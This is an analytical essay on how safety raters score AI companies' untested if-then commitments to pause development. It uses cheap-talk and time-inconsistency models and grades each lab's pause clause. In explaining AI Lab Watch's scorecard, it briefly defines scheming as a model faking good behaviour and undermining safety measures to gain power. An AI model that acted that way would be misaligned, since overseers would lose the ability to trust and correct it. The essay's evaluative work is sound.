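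Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the company had dropped its promise to pause. At least one reviewer sharply criticized the retreat, but reviewers also praised the framework's definitions, risk tiers and provision for outside review. The panel had also gained a new member. Because individual grades are confidential and each reviewer chooses how to weight the criteria, readers cannot tell whether, or by how much, the withdrawal lowered Anthropic's grade.

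#### Credit for signing a pledge

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework to grade. They still received a little credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek and Mistral stayed at F, and reviewers attributed a slight rise for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to those companies' dedicated safety teams.

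Even a small amount of credit is questionable here. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are among the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for publishing a framework. If reviewers counted those signatures, they gave credit for a promise both companies had already broken. The Information Sharing domain also has a separate indicator for the Seoul commitments, so a company may get credit twice for the same signature.

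Mistral objects that the Index penalizes open-source efforts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral publishes its models' weights, and its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. The objection has some merit for responses that depend on the developer keeping control, such as monitoring users or cutting off access. It is much weaker for if-then commitments about release, because Mistral can hold a model back until it publishes the weights, and it could say in advance which capabilities would lead it to withhold them.

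### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman's list of company commitments has no effect on his scores; AI Lab Watch announced it as "not connected to the scorecard". He still thinks companies should announce their good actions, partly so that they get credit for them. If a measure would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, he suggests that the company commit to taking it once there is assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and explain what would count as assurance.

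The scorecard itself covers seven categories. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) weighted them as follows:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
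| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Scheming here means that a model fakes good behavior and undermines safety measures to gain power. Multiplying each mark by its weight shows that risk assessment supplies about 12 of Anthropic's 27 points and safety research about 9.5. Nearly four fifths of its score therefore comes from two categories that mostly concern work a company does now, while planning adds less than one point. OpenAI got 0% for planning, although it had already promised in its framework to halt development at the Critical level.

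Some categories nevertheless concern dangers that had not yet arisen. Stein-Perlman writes that companies should prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse once their models make it possible, and to protect their weights from even the most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Many if-then commitments cover these subjects, but the emphasis here is on getting the safeguard ready, which a company can do before the trigger. The highest scores on the site's last version were 14% for preventing misuse and 5% for security.

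He weights each criterion by its current importance and by how much "signal" it provides. The second factor mildly discounts criteria that are weak evidence of a company's real safety. However, the discount is the same for every company, so it doesn't distinguish a company that means its promise from one that copied it.

Stein-Perlman has also considered how a rater could credit a promise before its trigger is met. A reader of the 2024 scorecard objected that it penalized companies for making their models open source. Stein-Perlman agreed there was a flaw and said the deployment criteria should generally depend on whether a company has a credible plan for when its models become powerful. For example, he thought a company should get the points for know-your-customer checks, which verify who its users are, if it already runs them or shows that it is prepared to introduce them at a stated threshold.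 He had not put much effort into spelling this out because he did not think it would change any company's score. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, before most of the cases to which the idea would have applied.

### Doubt about whether a company will follow through

The three raters allow for doubt, but none publishes an explicit discount for untested commitments. SaferAI's governance dimension comes fairly close, since it covers audits, risk officers, board oversight and whistleblower protection, which could make a company more likely to keep its word. But SaferAI adds the governance mark to the others. Google DeepMind's 12% for governance therefore lowers its average without reducing the 27% it gets for the safeguards it describes, even though weak governance is a reason to doubt that the company will implement those safeguards.

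The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can make the connection themselves. They found that xAI has no defined decision-making authority and no oversight body, and concluded that its thresholds are "effectively non-binding". They gave its framework a D, presumably a lower grade than the text alone would have earned, but the institute's method does not specify how much to deduct for non-binding thresholds.

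Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had proposed grading this separately in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Their rubric divides seven criteria into 21 indicators, and a grader gives each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The criteria cover effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can tell). For adherence, graders look at how difficult the commitments are, what resources the company has set aside, who is responsible for compliance, what incentives those people have, and whether they have enough independence to do the job. The paper suggests collecting grades through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their anonymous judgments over several rounds after seeing the group's answers.

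This rubric could distinguish between two companies that publish the same commitment. Both would get the same grade for effectiveness, but a company that had copied the wording and assigned nobody to carry it out would do badly on adherence. The overall grade would still depend on how a rater combined the two. A simple average of an A for effectiveness and an F for adherence would be a C, which is generous for a plan the company will not follow.

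## Full credit, no credit, or no score

A rater can choose from three simple rules for untriggered commitments. It can give face-value credit, meaning full points for what the commitment says. It can give no credit until the company has acted. Or it can mark the commitment as not scored, reporting it but leaving it out of the total. SaferAI's method comes closest to full credit, and AI Lab Watch's scorecard mostly ignores promises, but neither rater has adopted an explicit rule.

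The choice between full credit, no credit and no score can reverse a ranking. For example, a hypothetical scorecard might give 6 points for observed practice and 4 for untriggered commitments. Developer A promises a lot but does fairly little today. Developer B has the best current practice and one modest commitment. Developer C is almost as good as B in practice but has promised nothing.

| | A | B | C |
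|---|---|---|---|
| Observed practice (of 6) | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Untriggered commitments at face value (of 4) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with full credit (of 10) | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Total with no credit (of 10) | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Commitments left out of the total | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Range (of 10) | 3–7 | 4.5–5.5 | 4 |

A ranks first under full credit and last under the other two rules. B ranks above C under all three rules because it does better on both practice and promises, so the choice of rule only changes where A ranks relative to them.

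### Full credit

The argument for full credit goes like this:

1. The text of a commitment is public, and a rater can compare it with other companies' texts using the same criteria.
2. A published commitment gives critics a standard to hold the company to.
3. Nobody has seen the company break it.
4. The company should therefore get full points until somebody does.

Publishing a commitment can also do some good long before a model reaches the trigger, because it gives the company a reason to hire the people it will need. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing its ASL-3 safeguards in time. AI Lab Watch argues that announcing a good measure makes a company more likely to take it and encourages rivals to do the same. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company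 commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call that measure impractical.

The clean record is a much weaker reason. A company cannot break an if-then commitment before its trigger, so until then a clean record has a probability of 1 whether the company is sincere or not, and it should not change the rater's estimate. If the rater thought A was 50% likely to keep its promise when A published it, the estimate should still be 50% after two years without a breach.

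The appeal to critics depends on whether they can make a breach damaging to the developer. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the damage a leader suffers at home after making a public threat and then backing down. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* models this cost as rising while a public confrontation continues, which lets each side learn how far the other is willing to go.

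There is little historical evidence for audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would bind them, and the public cared more about the policy itself than about whether it matched the leader's words. In these crises, no public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. By analogy, customers who want a better model have little reason to punish a company for releasing it too soon.

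Snyder and Borghard also write that a leader can escape a commitment by arguing that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, or that some small gesture counted as carrying out the threat. AI developers can make similar arguments, and OpenAI did so when it read its requirement for internal cybersecurity safeguards narrowly.

A defender of full credit could argue that the threat of criticism keeps companies from making promises they don't expect to keep. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge that leaders who would be punished heavily for a bluff will tend to avoid bluffing, so audience costs may matter most where nobody can observe them. A company that fears its critics may likewise publish only what it expects to do. Publishing also gives critics something to hold a company to, as they could with xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty. These arguments justify some credit for publishing,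 but not A's four points, which in effect treat it as certain that a company will keep an expensive promise.

Full credit also makes copying the easiest way to improve a score. If C copies A's commitments into its own document, C's total rises from 4 to 8, passing A's 7. Stelling and colleagues concede that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

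### No credit

The case for no credit starts from the company's incentives:

1. A conditional promise costs almost nothing to publish.
2. A company that doesn't mean it benefits from a good score as much as one that does, so both will publish.
3. Even a company that means it may prefer not to pause when the time comes.
4. The text therefore reveals little about what the company will do, and should earn nothing until the company acts.

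Economists have studied insincere promises as a case of cheap talk, and sincere promises that the company later prefers to break as a case of time inconsistency.

#### Cheap talk

Talk is "cheap" in the technical sense when it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, though it can still matter because listeners act on it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company, Rayco, with a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. Suppose the demanding job gives Sally a payoff of 2 if she is able and 0 if she isn't, while the undemanding job gives her 0 if she is able and 1 if she isn't. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job instead pays so well that she gets 2 from it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

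A company facing a full-credit scorecard wants the four points whether or not it would ever pause, much like a Sally who wants the demanding job regardless.

There is also a middle case, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. They showed that in equilibrium the sender always divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one.

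A standard version of the model shows how this would work for a scorecard. Let $t$ be a company's real willingness to pause, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The rater wants to give a score equal to $t$, while the company wants a score of $t + b$, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual score and the one it wants. If there are two possible messages, "low" and "high", the cutoff between them is

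$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With $b = 0.1$ the cutoff is 0.3. Companies below it report "low" and get 0.15, the average for that group, while the rest report "high" and get 0.65. A company exactly at the cutoff would like a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching. A company at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "low". No equilibrium with three messages exists at this $b$. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, no equilibrium with two messages exists either, and every company gets 0.5 whatever it publishes.

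If a company has only published a commitment, a rater can therefore use the text to draw a coarse distinction, such as whether the company has promised to halt at all, but probably not a fine one between a 50% promise and a 75% promise. Awarding more points for promises also gives companies more reason to exaggerate, which increases $b$ and makes the promises less informative.

Under this theory, raters can still give weight to some of what companies publish. Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk is sometimes credible. They show that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker therefore babbles, but they consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. A sensible listener starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe them.

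Companies do share some interests with raters. They presumably do not want their models to cause a catastrophe, and a false promise can create trouble with employees or regulators who relied on it. Some companies also publish no framework, although copying one would be easy, so publishing one probably carries some information. These points are a reasonable objection to giving A and C the same zero for their commitments, but a poor reason to give A all four points.

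#### Time inconsistency

Suppose the rater could read the minds of A's executives and found that they fully intended to pause. A might still break the promise.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best plan today may not be the best choice later, even if the planner's goals never change and it foresees the consequences of its actions. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best option, so they build anyway and the government then builds the dams.

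The government's refusal to build dams was meant to influence where people would build, but by the time it has to act, they have already built. This problem arises even though nobody in the example is short-sighted. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely.

A promise to pause works similarly. Let $V$ be what the company gains before the trigger because people trust it to pause, such as easier recruitment, better grades and less pressure for regulation. Let $H$ be what it gains from the pause itself, mainly by avoiding harm and liability, and let $L$ be what it loses in revenue and in ground to rivals. When it makes the promise, the company prefers the whole plan to no plan if

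$$V + H > L.$$

When a model reaches the trigger, the company has already had $V$ and cannot lose it retroactively. It now prefers to pause only if

$$H > L.$$

With $V = 5$, $H = 3$ and $L = 6$, the plan is worth +2 at the start, so the company can promise in good faith. At the trigger, pausing is worth −3, even though the company has received no new information and its values haven't changed.

So a rater cannot use evidence of sincerity, such as a frank interview with a chief executive, to settle whether the company would still want to pause at the trigger, with a finished model and rivals close behind. The theory also gives raters a reason to be careful when a company explains that circumstances have changed. Sometimes they have, but a company facing these incentives would want to back out even if everything had gone as it expected. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two weeks after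 reporting that one of its thresholds was becoming harder to rule out. That timing fits the theory, but it also fits a genuine change of mind about whether pausing alone does any good.

#### Costly commitment

A company can escape this problem by changing its own future incentives. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described the general tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

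His example is a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will not go above 16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. A price of 17,000 would then cost him 22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse to pay it, and a seller who can see the bet has to believe him.

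Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a commitment costly. Leaders tie hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through, as the house buyer did. They sink costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilizing troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands. Fearon notes as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffs in the model does not apply in every real case.

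Tying hands adds a penalty $F$ for breaking the promise, so the company pauses if $H + F > L$. With the figures above, any penalty greater than 3 is enough. A pure sunk cost doesn't change the later choice, because the company has spent the money either way, but it may show that the company values the pause more than a rater assumed. Safeguards built in advance also shorten the delay the company would need. If they bring $L$ down from 6 to 2, the company will want to keep its promise even without a penalty.

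This kind of work resembles what Quek calls a reducible cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, roughly one the signaler incurs now and partly recovers by following through. In Quek's experiments, every kind of costly signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

Loss of reputation can also serve as the penalty, but Schelling notes that this works only if outsiders can observe both the promise and the outcome. A rater therefore has more reason to trust a promise about release than one about training, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it halts training.

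Costly commitments are the main difficulty for the no-credit rule. If A had agreed to pay a large penalty for breaking its promise, it would still get 3, the same as if it had published one unsupported sentence. A supporter of the rule can answer that the scorecard already counts finished safeguards and trained staff under observed practice and shouldn't count them twice. That answer works for sunk costs but less well for a penalty, which may produce nothing to observe until the company breaks its promise. A rater following the rule would have to count the penalty clause itself as observed practice and award points for it.

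Awarding no credit for untriggered commitments gives A a good reason to improve its practice, since that is the only way to gain points. But it gives C no reason to make promises, and A could delete all its commitments and keep its 3 points, even though critics would lose the standard they had been using.

### No score

Supporters of leaving commitments out object that both of the other rules invent a result:

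1. A score should record what has happened, or what the rater can infer from it.
2. Before the trigger, a company has neither kept nor broken its commitment.
3. A missing outcome is neither a pass nor a failure.
4. The rater should therefore report the commitment separately and calculate the score from everything else.

Giving an untriggered commitment no score reasonably describes the evidence, just as a student who hasn't yet sat an exam shouldn't get 100% or zero. But leaving the commitment points out of the average is not neutral. Dividing by 6 gives the same percentages as assuming that each company would earn the same share of the 4 commitment points as it earned of the practice points. That assumption gives A 2 commitment points, B 3, and C about 2.7, even though C has made no commitments.

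A rater can correct this by treating the absence of a promise as an observed fact. C then has four known zeros and scores 4 out of 10, or 40%. B has three known zeros and one open point, so it scores 4.5 out of 9, or 50%. All four of A's points are open, so it scores 3 out of 6, or 50%, and moves from last place to a tie with B for first. But the correction makes copying worthwhile again. If B adopts A's text, its three zeros become open points and its score rises to 75%, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

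Leaving untriggered commitments out of the score can also produce odd results once a company's commitments are triggered. Suppose A's models reach all its triggers and A keeps every commitment. A then scores 7 out of 10, or 70%, but still trails B, which has 75% without having had any commitment tested. Under the no-credit rule, A would lead 7 points to 4.5. If A instead broke every commitment, its score would fall from 50% to 30%. A company that expects to do badly therefore has a reason to set its thresholds high, or to conclude that a model falls just short of them.

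The results for untested promises are not missing by chance, which makes them harder to ignore. Companies choose their own triggers, and most of the responses tested so far have been added safeguards, which are much less burdensome than a long pause. Defenders of the rule can reply that it was never meant to predict anything, and that readers can see the untested promises listed beside the score. That is fair for readers who look at the list, but most people will repeat only the percentage.

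### Reporting a range

A range includes the commitments in the total without predicting whether the company will keep them. The low end is the company's score if it breaks all of them, and the high end is its score if it keeps all of them. The ranges for B and C do not overlap, so B ranks above C whatever happens. A could rank above both or below both. It ranks above C if it earns more than 1 of the 4 points for its untriggered commitments. To rank above B, it needs more than 1.5 of those points if B breaks its own commitment, and more than 2.5 if B keeps it.

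The width of each range shows how many points depend on untested promises: 4 for A, 1 for B and none for C. C has a single figure because it has promised nothing, but a casual reader could mistake that figure for the most reliable result in the table. The low end of each range assumes that broken promises earn zero. If the rater deducts points for a breach, A could end up below 3.

Many readers will still want one number and will take the midpoint, which gives A and B 5 each and C 4. This gives every company half credit, whatever the evidence about that company. The range is harder to game than the midpoint. If C copied A's commitments, its entry would change from 4 to 4–8, and readers could see from the unchanged low end that its practice had not improved.

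## Scoring the wording of a commitment

Face-value credit, such as Developer A's four points for untriggered commitments, depends on what a commitment would require if the company kept it, so a rater needs a way to score its wording. A simple grid splits each clause into eight elements and gives each element 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 16 per clause.

| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
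|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A belief or an undefined word | A described capability | A number with a defined baseline |
| Test and schedule | Neither | One of the two | A named test on a fixed schedule |
| Safety margin | None | Implied or mentioned without a size | A stated size |
| Response | Left for later | A goal or a general type of safeguard | Safeguards an outsider could check |
| Deadline | None | Vague | A date or a definite event, such as release |
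| Fallback if the response is not ready | None | Stops release or development | Stops both |
| Verb | "May", "consider" | "Aim", "expect" | "Will", "only if" |
| Exceptions | Open-ended | Limited by stated conditions | None |

For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is a change of belief, so it scores 0. He gives no test, margin, safeguards or deadline, so each of those also scores 0. "Would stop" scores 2 as a verb and 2 as a fallback, and the absence of exceptions scores another 2. The total is 6 out of 16, which is high given that no outsider could ever tell if Anthropic broke the promise.

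### The clauses on pausing in December 2026

Most frameworks contain several sentences about pausing development or withholding a model, and the rater's choice of sentence affects the score. The coding below uses each company's main clause on the subject. Earlier comparisons are little help because four of the five companies have since replaced the versions METR compared.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, contains two promises to delay, both in an appendix about competitors. The first, which the coding uses, applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer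 believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument for itself. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

OpenAI's clause, a promise to halt development at the Critical level, comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which also requires safeguards before release. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. A rater would have to recode the clause once OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

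Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind will release a model that reaches a threshold "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This condition does not apply to further development. A separate security condition does, but Google DeepMind can meet it by judging its existing security adequate.

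Meta announced the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). At the framework's Critical level, Meta will release a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", and will continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". The text that follows is stricter about development, because it also requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta could later cite whichever condition suited it.

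xAI renamed its risk management framework in June 2026, and it is now the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The company "will only proceed" with a model's development, sale or use if it determines that the risks are acceptable. A separate passage about incidents still contains the weaker wording that SaferAI marked, "may temporarily fully shut down". A rater who coded that passage would lower xAI's mark for the verb from 2 to 0.

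### Coding the clauses

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test and schedule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deadline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fallback | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Verb | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exceptions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total (of 16) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
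| Lowest of trigger, response and exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic has the most measurable trigger. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic compares that pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. A stricter rater might give 1 point, because someone still has to judge how much of the doubling comes from automation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe capabilities in words. Meta comes close to a number in one scenario, which covers finding and exploiting software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI refers to risk tiers and acceptable risk without defining either.

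No company commits to a named test on a fixed schedule. Meta writes that it does "not have a fixed set of evaluations" for every model, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific details in advance. OpenAI gets its point for setting indicator scores beforehand, and the others get theirs for saying when they will assess a model. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first external release. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year, which is slow for this industry, but it also requires evaluations before public release.

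All five companies allow for a safety margin in some way, but none gives its size. Anthropic's clause covers models it "will imminently develop", and Meta and OpenAI try to measure the most a model can do. xAI mentions "a margin of security". Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the real threshold. If a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind decides the model is still far from the real threshold, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That may be sensible if the alert was badly placed, but it lets the company move the margin after a model has used it up.

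The response is the set of safeguards that would let work continue. OpenAI gets 0 because it has yet to define its Critical standard. Google DeepMind also reserves the right to choose specific safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, but it recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the think tank RAND. For example, the level is "2+" for help with biological weapons and 4 for models that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic requires a strong argument instead of a list of controls. Meta names a target level of risk, and xAI lists measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that it would use "as appropriate".

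Most of these clauses use an event as the deadline, such as release, which outsiders can date to the day. Anthropic gets 1 point because "as needed" doesn't specify when a delay starts or how long it lasts. It sets a firmer deadline elsewhere in the policy, promising to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. For the fallback, Google DeepMind gets 1 point because it holds back the release but may continue development while its deployment safeguards are unfinished.

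The verbs get full marks partly because of which clauses were chosen. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing. A qualifier can also weaken a firm verb. At its Critical level, Meta promises to protect a model's weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The less dangerous High level, one step down, doesn't have this qualifier. Meta loses a point for the qualifier under exceptions.

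The totals are close together, and a gap of one or two points means little unless a second rater independently reaches the same marks. Adding up the points also has a flaw. xAI ties for first place with a clause that never defines unacceptable risk, and it gets full marks for having no exceptions, although a clause that leaves this undefined hardly needs any. To show that a company broke its commitment, an outsider has to establish that a model met the trigger, that the company did not make the required response and that no exception applied. A zero on any of these makes a breach very hard to prove, so a rater should publish the total alongside the lowest of the three marks, which is above zero only for Meta.

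### Competitor clauses

In the announcement of its current framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line at the time. The clause adds a second condition to the commitment. Let $C$ mean that OpenAI's model has reached the threshold, $S$ that OpenAI must apply the full safeguards, and $R$ that a rival has released a system of this kind. Without the clause, the commitment is

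$$C \Rightarrow S.$$

With it, OpenAI is firmly bound only if

$$C \text{ and not } R \Rightarrow S.$$

OpenAI has described $C$ at some length, but the announcement leaves $R$ undefined. Readers cannot tell who counts as a frontier developer, when a system is high-risk or which safeguards are comparable. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival had met the condition.

OpenAI gets 1 point because it limits the exception. It says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The public acknowledgment is the most useful limit for a rater because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made one. The limit on overall risk is weaker than it looks because it gets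 easier to meet the worse the rival behaves. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, criminals can already use that model, so another one adds less risk.

The exception could apply quite often. Suppose OpenAI has five rivals, and each has an independent 20% chance of releasing such a system by the time OpenAI's model reaches the threshold. The chance that at least one of them does is

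$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

OpenAI would then be firmly bound only about a third of the time, even if it always kept its word. The 67% would be lower if rivals tend to act alike, but it would rise with every new company that reached the frontier.

Competitors' behavior determines when Anthropic's promises take effect. Anthropic must delay if it is well ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, which may well be the most likely situation. If the same five rivals were all close behind Anthropic and each had an 80% chance of strong safeguards, the second promise would apply about 33% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all five, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack enough information.

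Google DeepMind can treat rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk, and it can judge its security adequate if it matches that of similar models. Google DeepMind scores 0 because it does not attach conditions like OpenAI's to these comparisons. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. One company could relax its safeguards because of a rival's release, and a third could then cite both, without any of the three breaking its own framework.

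Anthropic makes a serious case for competitor clauses, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. A rater can accept the argument and still award fewer points, because the clause requires the company to do less. But a company that admits it would not pause alone may be more believable than one that promises to pause whatever its rivals do. A competitor clause should therefore lower a commitment's face-value credit, but the commitment might deserve a smaller discount for the chance that the company breaks it.

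### Precise thresholds that ask for little

Anthropic gets 2 points for a trigger with numbers. It would get the same 2 points if the trigger were AI speeding up progress tenfold, although its models could then become far more dangerous before the commitment applied.

Even a doubling is demanding. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold gain. A year with a 60-fold gain would miss the threshold, since

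$$\frac{\ln 60}{\ln 9} \approx 1.86.$$

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count as a doubling, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It reasoned that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but AI could be doing much of the research without meeting this part of the trigger. Anthropic suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible.

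SaferAI's scores have the same weakness, because they reflect whether commitments exist, not how good they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes Anthropic's top overall grade partly to a "comparatively established safety framework", but a framework can be well established without requiring much. To judge quality, a rater needs to know how much harm a model just below the threshold could do under the company's ordinary safeguards. Stelling and colleagues want companies to answer this themselves with risk modeling that shows why the promised controls would keep the risk within a stated tolerance. Until companies do that, a rater could ask specialists for an estimate and publish it separately from the mark for wording.

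Companies can also word their commitments to score well on the rubric. xAI notes that it takes some of its terminology and risk categories from the EU's Code of Practice, so its framework partly reflects what a regulator asked for. It earned a point by mentioning a margin of security in a few words. It could raise its total from 11 to 13 by naming a benchmark, promising to run it every month and adding a 10% margin, all without defining acceptable risk, though its lowest mark would still be 0. To improve that lowest mark, a company could set a precise threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it. One check would be to ask the company to apply its clause to a model it has already released and publish its reasoning.

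### The case against early precision

A developer can commit to a precise rule before anyone knows enough to choose the right one. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for stronger safeguards when a model reached an early level of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that models at that level would not need those safeguards, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. Under the original rule, Anthropic would have spent money and staff time on the wrong problem.

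Anthropic also found that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. A requirement to test every three months led teams to spend time running evaluations that they could have spent improving them. Anthropic's current policy rejects specific lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". Google DeepMind says it chooses some safeguards late because it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. Stelling and colleagues concede that such discretion may be pragmatic, given the technical uncertainty.

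But companies also have a good reason to set specific standards early. Dangerous abilities may appear suddenly, and some of the harm could be irreversible, so a company that waits for better science may design its safeguards after it needs them. A company that leaves its standards vague can also lower them without anyone noticing.

The objection is strongest for the trigger, test, margin and response, which all depend on technical knowledge. It is much weaker for the deadline, fallback, verb and exceptions, which depend mainly on the company's willingness to commit. A company doesn't need better evaluations to decide whether to write "will" or "may". A rater could reasonably be lenient about the technical elements and strict about the rest, but that alone would reward empty promises. For example, xAI gets all 8 points for the elements that depend mainly on willingness and only 3 of 8 for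 the technical ones.

A better compromise is for a company to name its current test and threshold, and promise to use them until it publishes replacements with its reasons. It would have to publish any change before it saw the next model's results. The company could then update its test as the science improves, and outsiders would always have a definite rule to check. A rater could give such a clause the full 2 points even if specialists expected the test to be out of date within a year.

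### What precise wording does show

Precise wording lets people recognize a breach. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but it could identify them because the policy had specified numbers. xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty likewise let people recognize a breach.

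Anthropic's current statement, by comparison, is that it would "strongly consider pausing". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is consistent with the statement, but a decision to carry on after a serious discussion would be too. The pause is therefore some evidence of Anthropic's conduct, but a rater cannot use it to check whether the company kept this promise.

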